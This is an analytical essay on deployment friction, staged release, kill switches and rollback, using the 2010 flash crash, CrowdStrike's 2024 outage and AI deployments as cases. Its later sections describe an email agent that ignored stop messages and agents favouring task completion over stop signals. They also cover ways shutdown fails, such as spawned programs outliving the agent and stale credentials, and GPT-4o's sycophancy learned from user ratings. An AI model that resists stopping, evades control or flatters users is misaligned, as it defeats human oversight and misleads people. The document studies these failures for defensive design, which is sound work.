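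That survey is more than two years old, so it doesn't measure how quickly people have handed work to AI since. The average can also be low even if a few organisations move very fast, and a failure at just one of them may cause widespread damage.

The more serious objection is that some consequential work has no regulator to slow it down. No agency has to approve a change to a cloud provider's routing software, even though hospitals and banks depend on such providers. If SIGOPS is right, programmers are already applying AI there as hastily as anywhere else. Amazon's agent Kiro, for example, caused an outage in mainland China by acting on infrastructure with few barriers in its way. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection and argue that people can and must regulate new areas as they arise. Their example is the trading curbs that followed the stock-market crash of May 2010, which came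 too late to prevent that crash.

### Shu and Wei's ratio

Shu and Wei, in a little-known preprint, try to express the loss of friction as a formula. They define deployment friction as a ratio of two costs:

*F* = cost of carrying out a decision reliably / cost of making the decision

They then assume that the number of decisions a system makes per period grows by α*C*/*F* from one period to the next, where *C* is its budget of computing power or other capability, *F* is friction, and α is a constant for efficiency. When friction halves, the same budget adds twice as many decisions.

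Suppose that in a shop without AI, a clerk's time to decide on a refund costs $4, and the form, second signature and bank transfer cost another $8. The friction is 8/4 = 2. In a shop where an AI assistant is connected directly to the payment system, deciding costs 4 cents and sending the payment costs 2 cents, so the friction is 0.5. If α*C* is 100 in both shops, the shop with clerks adds 50 refund decisions per period and the shop with the assistant adds 200.

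But the ratio can rise when it should fall. Suppose a new model cuts the cost of deciding from 4 cents to 0.4 cents, while payment still costs 2 cents. Each refund is now cheaper, yet the friction has risen from 0.5 to 5, and the formula adds only 20 decisions per period instead of 200. This is awkward for a theory about AI, since the preprint stresses that AI makes decisions cheap.

The ratio also leaves out the cost of reversal. One shop may give refunds as store credit, which it can cancel for a week, while another sends cash immediately. If deciding on and paying a refund costs both shops the same, they have the same friction, although the first has a week to correct a mistake and the second may have no time at all. Shu and Wei consider reversal elsewhere, when they define irreversible decisions and the share of an AI system's decisions that takes effect without anyone outside the system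 substantively reversing them, but the ratio includes neither. It therefore measures how cheaply decisions take effect, not how long people have to undo them.

Shu and Wei calculate a system's control mass by multiplying four things: how many decisions it makes per period, their average impact, the number of places where each takes effect, and the share that nobody outside reverses. The preprint's main result, a "boundary stabilization theorem", is that an AI system will always have less control mass than the most powerful human institution around it if three conditions hold. The AI has no authority over decisions that are hard to reverse. It has no direct control of critical resources such as weapons, computing clusters or capital accounts. And its power to expand its own abilities and permissions grows no faster than a limit that outsiders set and review.

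Many small reversible decisions can add up to more control than a few large ones, so the conclusion does not follow. Suppose an online shop lets an AI system choose which products each visitor sees first. The AI makes 100,000 choices a day, each with an impact of 1, and nobody reverses them. The managers make 10 decisions a day about what to stock, each with an impact of 1,000. If every decision takes effect in one place, the AI has a control mass of 100,000 and the managers have 10,000. Yet the managers could change any ranking tomorrow, and the AI controls no critical resource and cannot expand its own powers.

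The proof is flawed because it limits the AI's control only in "sovereignty-relevant" areas, which the conditions already restrict, whereas the theorem states a limit on the AI's control as a whole. Limiting how fast permissions grow also does not limit how large they eventually become, unless the reviewers at some point refuse any further growth.

Requiring a person to approve decisions that are hard to reverse may still be a good rule, because the added friction gives people a chance to reconsider that they would not otherwise have. But Shu and Wei have not proved that such rules keep people in charge, and they acknowledge that their model needs testing against real organisations.

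### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

A delay of only five seconds proved useful during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC, reconstructed the crash and closely documented the delay's effects in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints their summary.

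The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time it used a program set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

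High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program sold faster when trading volume was high, even though hardly any real buyers were left. Offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the price dropped by 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.

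At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't carry any out during the pause (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The safeguard was meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. When trading resumed five seconds later, some of the pressure to sell had eased and more buyers had come forward. The price steadied and then began to rise.

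In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analysed records of individual trades and found that the E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4 per cent in the 23 minutes after it. They conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it, and they recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening.

Nobody could have diagnosed the crash in five seconds, but the recovery didn't depend on a diagnosis. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. The pause seems to have interrupted a loop in which rapid trading led to even faster selling, and it gave buyers a moment to place orders before the price moved again. The case is therefore good evidence that a short delay can help automated systems settle, but weaker evidence that people use such delays to think.

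A single case also cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. But the timing fits closely, and slides that the SEC (2010) presented later that month also show the rebound starting at the pause. The market still did not return to normal at once. CFTC staff found that the number of orders waiting in the market stayed much lower than before, according to a report by FIA, a futures-industry association.

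Pauses had a different effect on individual shares. At about 2:45 many trading firms' own systems stopped automatically so that staff could check whether the prices were real and how much risk the firm was carrying. Each pause was sensible on its own, but because many firms paused at once while sell orders kept arriving, some shares had almost no buyers. Some firms switched to manual trading and could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume. A few shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000.

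Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades. A customer who had sold at half price fell short of that threshold, so the sale was not cancelled. The exchange's pause had stopped both buyers and sellers, whereas the firms' pauses mainly removed buyers.

Regulators and exchanges soon added a pause that applied across all US markets. If the price of a covered share moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes.

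Later research on trading halts has had mixed results. Brugler and Linton, two Cambridge economists, found that suspending trading in one share may not improve trading in that share, but helps keep disorder from spreading to others when the market is falling. They found the reverse in a rising market. According to Markets Media, the World Federation of Exchanges, whose members operate these halts, judged that the American halts of March 2020 had eased the pressure on the market.

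### Friction that designers add to interfaces

A pause can also come before a single person's decision. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, propose that the law require some friction in digital products, such as a delay before a social media post appears. Their title refers to American free-speech law, which lets governments regulate when, where and how people speak more readily than what they say. They argue that a delay on every post, regardless of content, would count as a time, place and manner restriction.

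Frischmann wants delay only in some places. In an interview, *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, he points out that towns put speed bumps on some residential streets and use other measures on highways, and that nobody wants a bump every five yards. A delay should give people time to think of alternatives or consider the consequences. *Slow Software* similarly proposes adding friction only in selected places.

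*Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) sorts useful friction into four types, according to what it helps people do:

- resist an impulse, as when the social network X asks users to read an article before sharing it
- notice what they do out of habit, as when a writing tool highlights gendered pronouns
- take an action they would otherwise neglect, as when a Tesla requires the driver to keep hold of the steering wheel
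- value something other than efficiency, a type in which the paper includes the open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments

The first two types are the most relevant to correction, because they can help someone catch a mistake before it takes effect. The paper also distinguishes friction for users from friction for developers. X's reading prompt is friction for users. It reaches people only when they are about to share something, and does not affect whoever wrote what they are sharing or the algorithm that promoted it. The company, then called Twitter, added friction for developers when it invited hackers to look for bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and they found several hidden biases. The paper offers the four types as a way to think about design and does not test how well any of them works.

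Some evidence suggests that a pause can change what people decide with an AI system's help, at least in experiments. *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, by La Rosa and Beretta, describes cognitive forcing functions, which make people think for themselves before they see the AI's answer. One makes the user wait some seconds for the answer, another shows it only to users who ask, and a third offers it only as a second opinion. La Rosa and Beretta take these designs from a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, whose title says that such functions "can reduce overreliance on AI".

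La Rosa and Beretta doubt that such results carry over directly to larger settings. The experiments mostly involved one person working with one AI system under controlled conditions, whereas a hospital or an emergency service has many people and machines making decisions that depend on each other. They warn that these designs may be useless or even harmful when time is short. Too many interruptions can also frustrate people or become so familiar that people ignore them. A clerk who has to confirm every refund will probably soon do so without reading. A shop might do better to ask for confirmation only when a refund is unusually large or falls outside the returns policy.

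People may also get round friction on purpose. WhatsApp restricted message forwarding to curb false news, and policymakers and academics widely praised the restrictions. In *Fact and Friction*, a team of legal and technical scholars confirmed many of the company's claims about the restrictions but also found many ways to circumvent them. Designers who add friction to software therefore have to test it against people who do not want to wait.

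## When friction delays the repair as well

The main objection to relying on friction to slow changes to a system is that it can also slow repairs, because a repair is a change too. For example, urgent fixes may have to wait for the same approvals as new features.

The supplier that installs its refund assistant by hand in 10 shops a day has reached 300 shops when somebody finds the fault on day 30. If the same installers deliver the fix at the same rate, the last shop gets it on day 60. Each shop will have run the faulty version for 30 days, for a total of 9,000 shop-days. If the supplier could instead switch the fault off everywhere on day 30, the average shop would have run the assistant for only 15 days and the total would be about 4,500 shop-days, so the slow repair causes half of the harm.

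The objection doesn't justify removing the friction. A supplier that switched the assistant on for 10,000 shops on the first day and fixed them all at once on day 30 would cause 300,000 shop-days of wrong refunds. In this example, slowing the spread prevents more harm than speeding up the repair, and doing both prevents the most. The design rule is therefore to slow the spread of harm and speed up correction, which requires an organisation to treat deployment friction and repair friction separately.

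### Four combinations of friction

High friction of both kinds was normal when somebody had to install software on each machine. The payments company Stripe has low friction of both kinds. According to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year, and its systems automatically rolled back 1,100 of them because they failed checks. The security company CrowdStrike had the worst combination in July 2024, when it sent out a faulty update within minutes and many customers then had to repair their computers by hand.

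The table applies the refund assistant's numbers to each combination. The supplier reaches either 10 shops a day or 10,000 on the first day. In every case, somebody finds the fault on day 30, and the supplier then fixes either every shop at once or 10 a day.

| Deployment friction | Repair friction | Example | Shop-days with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A cloud service that adds customers gradually and has an off-switch | About 4,500 |
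| High | High | Software that somebody installs by hand on each machine | About 9,000 |
| Low | Low | Stripe's payment software | 300,000 |
| Low | High | CrowdStrike's update of July 2024 | About 5,300,000 |

The last figure is so large because fixing 10,000 shops at 10 a day takes 1,000 days. A real supplier would hire more installers, but finding them would take time.

Stripe looks bad in the table only because of the assumption that a fault goes unnoticed for 30 days. If automatic checks caught the fault within an hour, it would affect 10,000 shops for a total of only about 400 shop-days. A company that notices faults quickly can therefore do without much deployment friction, though it is still exposed to faults that its checks cannot detect. We can't tell from Stripe's figures how many of the 1,100 rollbacks were false alarms.

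An organization can separate the two kinds of friction by setting stricter requirements for changes that extend what a system does than for changes that restrict it. A shop could require two managers to approve raising the assistant's refund limit but let any clerk switch refunds off. The off switch has to be built in advance. Developers cannot roll back a mobile app that customers have already installed, so careful ones ship a risky new feature switched off and turn it on remotely later, which means they can also turn it off again. As paddo points out, adding the switch during an outage requires the release people are trying to avoid.

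Restricting a system can do harm. Customers with valid claims have to wait while refunds are off, and Knight Capital made its losses worse by going back to an earlier version of its software. But when people wrongly switch a system off, they can usually see the damage at once and end it by switching the system back on.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. The company updated it in two ways, one with much more friction than the other. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that new versions of the program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small configuration files, which define the suspicious behaviour the program looks for, skipped these stages. CrowdStrike sent these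 out several times a day because attackers keep changing their methods, according to its *Technical Details* (2024).

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file to detect a newly observed misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to communicate with each other. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file made the company's software compare a 21st value, but the software supplied a list of only 20. It therefore read memory beyond the end of the list, which crashed Windows. The tool that checked files before release missed the mistake because it was also designed for 21 values.

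CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had hit 8.5 million Windows devices by then, which works out to about 109,000 a minute. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the effects were much wider because many of the devices belonged to enterprises that run critical services.

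Withdrawing the bad file within 78 minutes was quick for software on millions of computers, but it only protected computers that had not yet received the file. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so that it can catch malware that starts before the user's programs. A computer with the bad file could therefore crash every time it restarted, before it could download the good one.

CrowdStrike advised customers to restart each machine on a wired connection, which comes online faster than Wi-Fi and gave the machine a better chance of fetching the corrected file. If that failed, somebody had to repair the machine by hand. One method for cloud servers was to detach the disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the faulty file and move the disk back. Computers with encrypted disks could also need a recovery key, so encryption, which protects data from thieves, also slowed the repair. If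 half of the 8.5 million devices had each needed 15 minutes of somebody's time, the repair would have taken more than a million hours.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. Two days later, the number of Falcon's Windows installations online was more than 97 per cent of the previous week's, and by 29 July it was about 99 per cent, a shortfall close to normal variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they probably understate how many of the crashed ones were still down. Even so, they show that restoring the crashed computers took much longer than stopping the failure, roughly ten days compared with 78 minutes.

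If CrowdStrike had released the file to 1 per cent of these computers first and noticed the crashes as quickly, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 per cent would have waited a few hours for protection against the new attack method.

Still, CrowdStrike had a reason to keep friction low. Attackers had found a new method, and the file was a kind of repair, meant to defend customers against it. But the fast route used for such repairs also delivered a new fault. This is a difficulty for the design rule, because staff who want to fix things quickly will want a route with fewer checks, and a fix sent that way can be as faulty as any other change.

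According to paddo, the same thing happened at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. A change to database permissions produced an oversized bot-detection file, which crashed the program that read it and caused an outage of nearly six hours. In both cases, a data file that the company treated as less risky than code triggered an existing fault in the code.

After July 2024, CrowdStrike and Microsoft worked on both kinds of friction. CrowdStrike now sends configuration files to successively larger groups of computers, pausing after each one to collect data, and customers can decide when and where to accept them. Microsoft also asks for gradual updates, and is moving security products out of the core of Windows, where a crash takes the whole computer down. To speed up repair, it developed Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a computer that cannot start fetch a fix over the internet.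 SecurityWeek's *After CrowdStrike Outage, Microsoft Debuts ‘Quick Machine Recovery’ Tool* explains that staff would no longer need physical access to the machine. Directions on Microsoft (2025), which advises Microsoft's customers, cautions that Microsoft still has to supply the fix, and that encrypted disks will probably still force people to deal with some computers one at a time.

### What surveys of software teams find

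A single incident at one company doesn't show whether fast delivery generally makes software less stable. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals every year. DORA long held that speed and stability go together, and that the best teams release more often and fail less.

DORA used to count the time a team takes to restore service as a measure of stability, along with the share of releases that fail. *DORA 2025* (2025), from RedMonk, an analyst firm that has Google among its clients, reports that DORA reclassified restoration time in 2024 because the failure rate did not follow the same pattern as the other measures. Restoration time now counts as a measure of speed, next to how often a team releases and how long a change takes to reach users. Teams that release quickly thus seem to recover quickly as well. This fits the objection,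 since it suggests that the two kinds of friction rise and fall together in ordinary organisations, though it doesn't show that they have to.

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025 for its newest annual report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), and found that 90 per cent used AI at work. In the 2024 survey, people who used AI more reported slower delivery and less stability. In 2025, heavier users reported faster delivery but still less stability. For the 2025 links with speed and stability, DORA estimated the difference between two people with the same traits, surroundings and working processes, one of whom uses AI more.

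In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025), who leads the programme, attributes the trade-off to organisations with weak foundations. He told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. He thinks the instability may fade as people learn to use the tools. The survey cannot yet show whether he is right, because a team that has just adopted AI and a team that will always be unstable with it would give similar answers in 2025.

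These results have other limits. The respondents rated themselves and their teams, and RedMonk doubts that employees can judge such matters accurately or will always answer honestly. The estimate for two similar people can account only for traits that DORA asked about. The survey measures stability by counting failed releases and unplanned fixes, so it does not show how much harm a failure did. The answers are more than a year old, and coding tools have changed a lot since.

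More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is no stronger. paddo cites a June 2026 survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, in which 78 per cent of 200 engineering leaders reported more incidents traceable to AI-written code. Yet 94 per cent rated such code better than human-written code at the time of review. In activity data from 22,000 developers, Faros AI found that the number of changes merged without any review had risen by 31.3 per cent. As paddo notes, neither firm matched individual changes to later failures, so the cause remains unproven.

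Faster coding can also move the delay to a later stage. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった?」* (2026), a Japanese article on a DORA report about the returns on AI, describes how testing and change approval become the bottleneck once developers write code much faster. An urgent fix then waits in a longer queue, unless the team lets it skip ahead of new features.

### Security fixes that have to wait

In security, a queue like this can be dangerous. A security hole is a fault that does no harm until somebody exploits it. The fix, called a patch, helps only once people have installed it, so a known hole stays open for as long as friction delays the repair.

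Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports on a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Organisations took an average of 18.4 days to deploy a fix after identifying a security problem in their code, and 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised passwords and keys. Revoking a key can break every service that depends on it, so security staff and engineers first have to arrange a replacement.

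The survey also suggests that haste in deployment can slow repair. When asked what kept them from fixing security problems before release, 39 per cent of organisations named pressure to release quickly and 35 per cent feared slowing development. An average of 19 per cent of serious problems had reached the live system in the previous 90 days, and 82 per cent of organisations said AI-driven development had increased the number of updates to their cloud systems. These organisations are close to the worst combination in the table, in which new features go out fast and fixes arrive late. However, Palo Alto Networks sells products for these problems, and the survey's averages depend on what respondents could remember or look up.

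AI makes delay more harmful if it helps attackers find holes sooner. Suppose a company finds a hole on day 0 and needs 18.4 days to fix it. If attackers find it on day 30, the delay does no harm. If AI tools let them find it on day 5, they can exploit it for 13.4 days. Publishing a patch can help attackers find the hole even sooner, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A supplier that releases a security patch in stages may therefore alert attackers while most customers are still unprotected.

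In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models are making it easier to find security holes but doubt that governments should respond by restricting the models. They point out that automatic tools for finding holes have outperformed unaided people for years and have been free to use. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting the release of a powerful AI model would gain a few months at most, since models that anyone can download are only months behind. They would rather invest in patching and in rewards for people who report holes.

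A few months is plenty for a company that can fix a hole in 18 days, but it may be far too little for a hospital whose supplier must visit to repair its equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences. The history of search tools shows only that defenders can find holes first. If AI finds a thousand holes in a month and staff can fix a hundred, knowing about the other nine hundred is of little use to the defender. The case for resilience therefore depends on lowering repair friction, and delaying a model's release may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to lower it.

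### What a delay is worth

Whether to wait depends on what people expect to learn and what they can undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions such as whether to build on unspoilt land. They showed that if a step is irreversible and better information may arrive later, waiting has a value of its own, called option value, because it leaves people free to act on what they learn.

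Suppose a company has a new AI system with an 80 per cent chance of being sound and a 20 per cent chance of being faulty. The company will gain 10 (in millions of dollars, say) if the system is sound and lose 60 if it is faulty. It can release the system at once, with or without a means of rollback, or wait until it knows whether the system is sound. Waiting reduces the gain by 2.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
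|---|---|---|
| Release now with no way back | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 | −4 |
| Wait, then release only if sound | 0.8 × (10 − 2) | 6.4 |
| Release now with rollback that limits the loss to 15 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 | 5 |
| Release now with rollback that limits the loss to 5 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 | 7 |

If the company could neither wait nor roll back, its best choice would be never to release the system, which is worth 0. Being able to wait and learn raises the value of its best choice to 6.4. Rollback that limits the loss to 15 is useful but not as good as waiting. Once rollback limits the loss to less than 8, releasing at once is better than waiting, so good rollback can replace delay.

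Waiting also becomes less attractive when the delay does more harm. If it reduced the gain by 4 instead of 2, waiting would be worth only 4.8, and even the weaker rollback would be a better choice. This is often true of security patches, since a known hole stays open in the meantime.

These figures depend on who bears the loss. If the company bears only a tenth of the loss of 60 and its customers bear the rest, releasing at once with no way to roll back is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 to the company. It would then prefer this to waiting, even though the company and its customers together would expect to lose 4.

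The weakest assumption is that waiting reveals whether the system is faulty. Suppose the company uses the wait to run tests that pass every sound system but catch only half of the faulty ones. It will then release a faulty system 10 per cent of the time, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.1 × 60 = 0.4 instead of 6.4. If the tests catch 90 per cent of faulty systems, waiting is worth 5.2, about the same as the weaker rollback.

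CrowdStrike's fault went undetected for nearly five months. In February 2024, the company released the version of Falcon that contained it. A stress test in March did not expose it, and four earlier configuration files worked as expected. The tests and the earlier files all used a wildcard, which accepts any value, for the 21st piece of information, so the program never had to look for it. Running the same tests for another five months would not have revealed the fault.

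People often learn more from limited use than from waiting. If the company first releases its system to 5 per cent of users, and a fault at that stage does 5 per cent of the damage, the company loses 3 instead of 60 when the system is faulty. Even if this stage takes as long as the tests did, it is worth about 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 3 = 5.8. That is less than the value of perfect knowledge but much more than the value of poor tests.

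However, a small trial has to last long enough for the fault to show. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, to three changes, as paddo recounts. One of them, an instruction telling the model to be less wordy, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for such changes, but paddo doubts that showing a change to 5 per cent of users for six hours would reveal a problem that users only start complaining about three weeks later.

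Rollback has the same weakness, since the company can't roll back a fault it hasn't noticed. If it notices only half of its faults in time to roll back, the average loss from a faulty system rises from 5 to 32.5. Releasing at once is then worth 8 − 0.2 × 32.5 = 1.5 instead of 7.

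## Stopping a failure and returning to an earlier version

Staged release improves the odds of noticing a fault while few people have the new version. If the fault reaches everyone, people need ways to restrict the system, stop it or return to the previous version. Each of these measures has failed or nearly failed in a recent case, often because people had come to rely on the system they wanted to withdraw.

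### How a staged release works

Suppose a refund assistant handles 20,000 sessions a day and its supplier has a new version ready. The supplier gives the new version to a random 5 per cent of customers, while everyone else keeps the old one. Random choice matters because volunteers may be more experienced or more forgiving than other customers. Both versions also have to run on the same days, or a holiday sale could explain any difference between them.

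The supplier then compares error rates. Suppose the old version grants a wrong refund in 1 per cent of sessions. If the new one is no worse, its 1,000 sessions on the first day should contain about 10 wrong refunds. If staff find 20, the supplier should withdraw the new version, because chance would produce 20 or more only about once in 300 trials. Finding 13 would be weak evidence, since chance produces 13 or more about one time in five, so the supplier could hold the share at 5 per cent for a few more days to collect more sessions. If the rates stay close, it widens access to perhaps 25 per cent, compares again, and then gives everyone the new version. It should set the threshold for withdrawal beforehand, because people who have worked on a release for months will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

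### What 300,000 clean sessions can show

A comparison like this works well for common errors. With a rare and serious failure, the supplier hopes to see no cases at all, and it needs to know how much reassurance that gives. The earlier formula for the chance that *n* independent sessions all go well, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The supplier looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

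e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3

After *n* sessions without a failure, the supplier can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To be that confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the supplier needs 300,000 sessions without a failure. At 1,000 sessions a day, that takes 300 days.

A service with 10 million sessions a day could collect 300,000 sessions in three days from 1 per cent of its traffic. But a failure rate just under 1 in 100,000 would still mean almost 100 failures a day after full release. The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises every failure. If reviewers catch only half, the supplier needs 600,000 sessions without a reported failure.

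More sessions do not help detect slow harms, which may take weeks to appear, as the problems with Claude Code did. A small random share of users also includes few of the people most at risk. If bad advice would be dangerous for 1 user in 10,000, a stage with 50,000 users includes about five such users.

A model can also become more dangerous after it has passed every stage of a staged release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a company, after a long period of safe use, raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Tools that let the model work on its own used to stall after a few minutes. With the higher limit they become practical, and somebody uses them to run a campaign against a small country's government. The staged release could not have revealed this danger, because it came from what people later built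 around the model.

### Responses short of a full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues argue that developers should prepare "deployment corrections" to use if a released model turns out to be dangerous. They describe five kinds, which a developer can combine.

| Response | Examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain accounts, or keep access only for an approved list | The developer has to know who its users are, which is hard when they come through another company's app |
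| Limit frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, or the number of applications built on the model | Legitimate users slow down along with harmful ones |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can handle at once, limit how far it acts alone | Filters block some harmless requests, and prompts over the new length stop working |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing and other tools | The developer has to check what customers do with the model, and applications that need the tools break |
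| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power, or destroy it | Everything built on the model may break, which in some industries could cost lives |

The right response depends on the threat. A cap on prompts limits how much misinformation someone can produce. It does little against a request for a dangerous pathogen, where a single answer may be enough, so a filter is better there. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for using mild responses and a high one for severe responses. They would automate a response where a person would be too slow, but an automatic system that reacts to false alarms would repeatedly withdraw a sound model.

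A developer that takes a model offline also loses revenue during the outage, and customers may sue or leave for a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts to permit these corrections in advance and to require fallbacks for safety-critical customers, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. They warn that uptime guarantees could push a company to restore a dangerous model too early. They suggest an insurance pool, like those shipowners use, to cover part of the loss when a company has to withdraw a model.

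OpenAI and Anthropic have since used several of these responses. OpenAI changed a model's standing instructions and then rolled the model back in April 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Mythos 5 for approved organisations, and Fable 5, with strong filters, for everyone else. Neither company's account of these measures mentions the framework, and a company can use a few of its tools without having the prepared plan it recommends.

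It is also unclear who at an AI developer may order a restriction. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) describes a typical developer based on public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These documents describe some ability to pause or restrict a model, or to switch its work to a weaker trusted model or to people. They name who may let staff use a model before its audit is complete, but not who may order a pause, restriction or switch. The paper acknowledges that someone may have this authority without being named in public documents.

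Correcting a failure would take longer if it were unclear who had the authority to act. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model starts misbehaving between 1 and 2 a.m., and the security team finishes its analysis at 5 a.m., when the chief executive is asleep. The team's leader shuts the model down at once because a written plan allows it.

### Stop commands that need the agent's cooperation

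People often try to stop an AI agent by telling it to stop. In 2026, a researcher at Meta sent stop messages to an agent working on email, but it did not stop.

A typed instruction to stop works only if the program running the agent delivers it before the next action and the model then follows it. Closing the program, or cancelling the password the agent uses to reach the mailbox, does not depend on the model's response. An ordinary user may not know how to do either, or may be away from the computer running the agent.

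Carlucci and colleagues list this weakness among the ways control over a coding agent could fail. If a shutdown needs the agent's cooperation, an unresponsive agent can delay it indefinitely. An agent may also have learned in training to favour finishing a task over obeying a signal to stop.

Their list shows that even a forced stop can fail:

- The agent has started other programs, which keep running after it ends.
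- Staff have reduced the agent's permissions, but it still holds a credential issued before the change.
- An automated system has already picked up the agent's faulty output and passed it on.
- The stop arrives halfway through an operation, for example after the agent has deleted an old file and before it has written the new one.

The last case is a reason to design the task as well as the switch. If the agent finishes writing the new file before deleting the old one, people can interrupt it at any point without losing both. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and group them into a few dozen types. They present these as possibilities for developers to check and do not claim that any has occurred.

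A stop can also come too late because nobody was watching. In the public documents that give a figure, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, when a stop command can prevent only later sessions. An agent that works for hours without a check could finish the whole job before anyone sees the first warning.

### What a rollback has to restore

After stopping a faulty AI system, people may want to restore an earlier version. This is harder than reinstalling an old program, because an AI assistant's behaviour depends on several things that can change separately.

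| Part | What it is | What can happen if it is not restored |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that the model learned in training | The model itself keeps the fault |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions to the model | The old model follows instructions written for the new one |
| Tools | Programs the model can use, such as a payment system | The old model sends requests in a format that the payment system no longer accepts |
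| Stored memory | Notes saved from earlier sessions | The old model acts on false notes that the faulty version wrote |
| Connected data | Documents and databases that the model reads | The old model applies a returns policy that somebody has since edited wrongly |

Suppose the faulty refund assistant noted in 500 customers' records that they qualify for late refunds. The supplier restores last week's weights and system prompt, but the old version reads the notes and keeps paying the refunds. Deleting all notes from the past week would solve this but also erase correct information from customers, such as a new address. If each note records which version wrote it, staff can at least find the doubtful ones.

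Coding agents have a similar problem. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent reads the existing code before each task and adds to it afterwards, so over months the tests and documentation increasingly reflect its own judgements. An older model restored by a rollback would then infer what is normal from the newer model's work.

The restored parts also have to work together, and Knight Capital's earlier software no longer worked with the orders it received. An earlier version may also have the same fault, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer may have to withdraw previous versions too, until it knows whether they are safe.

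### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, is one of the best-documented rollbacks of an AI model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

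OpenAI had combined several changes, meant to make better use of feedback, stored memory and recent information, that each looked beneficial on their own. One change affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces answers and the developer adjusts it towards those that score well. OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter post on the rollback, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

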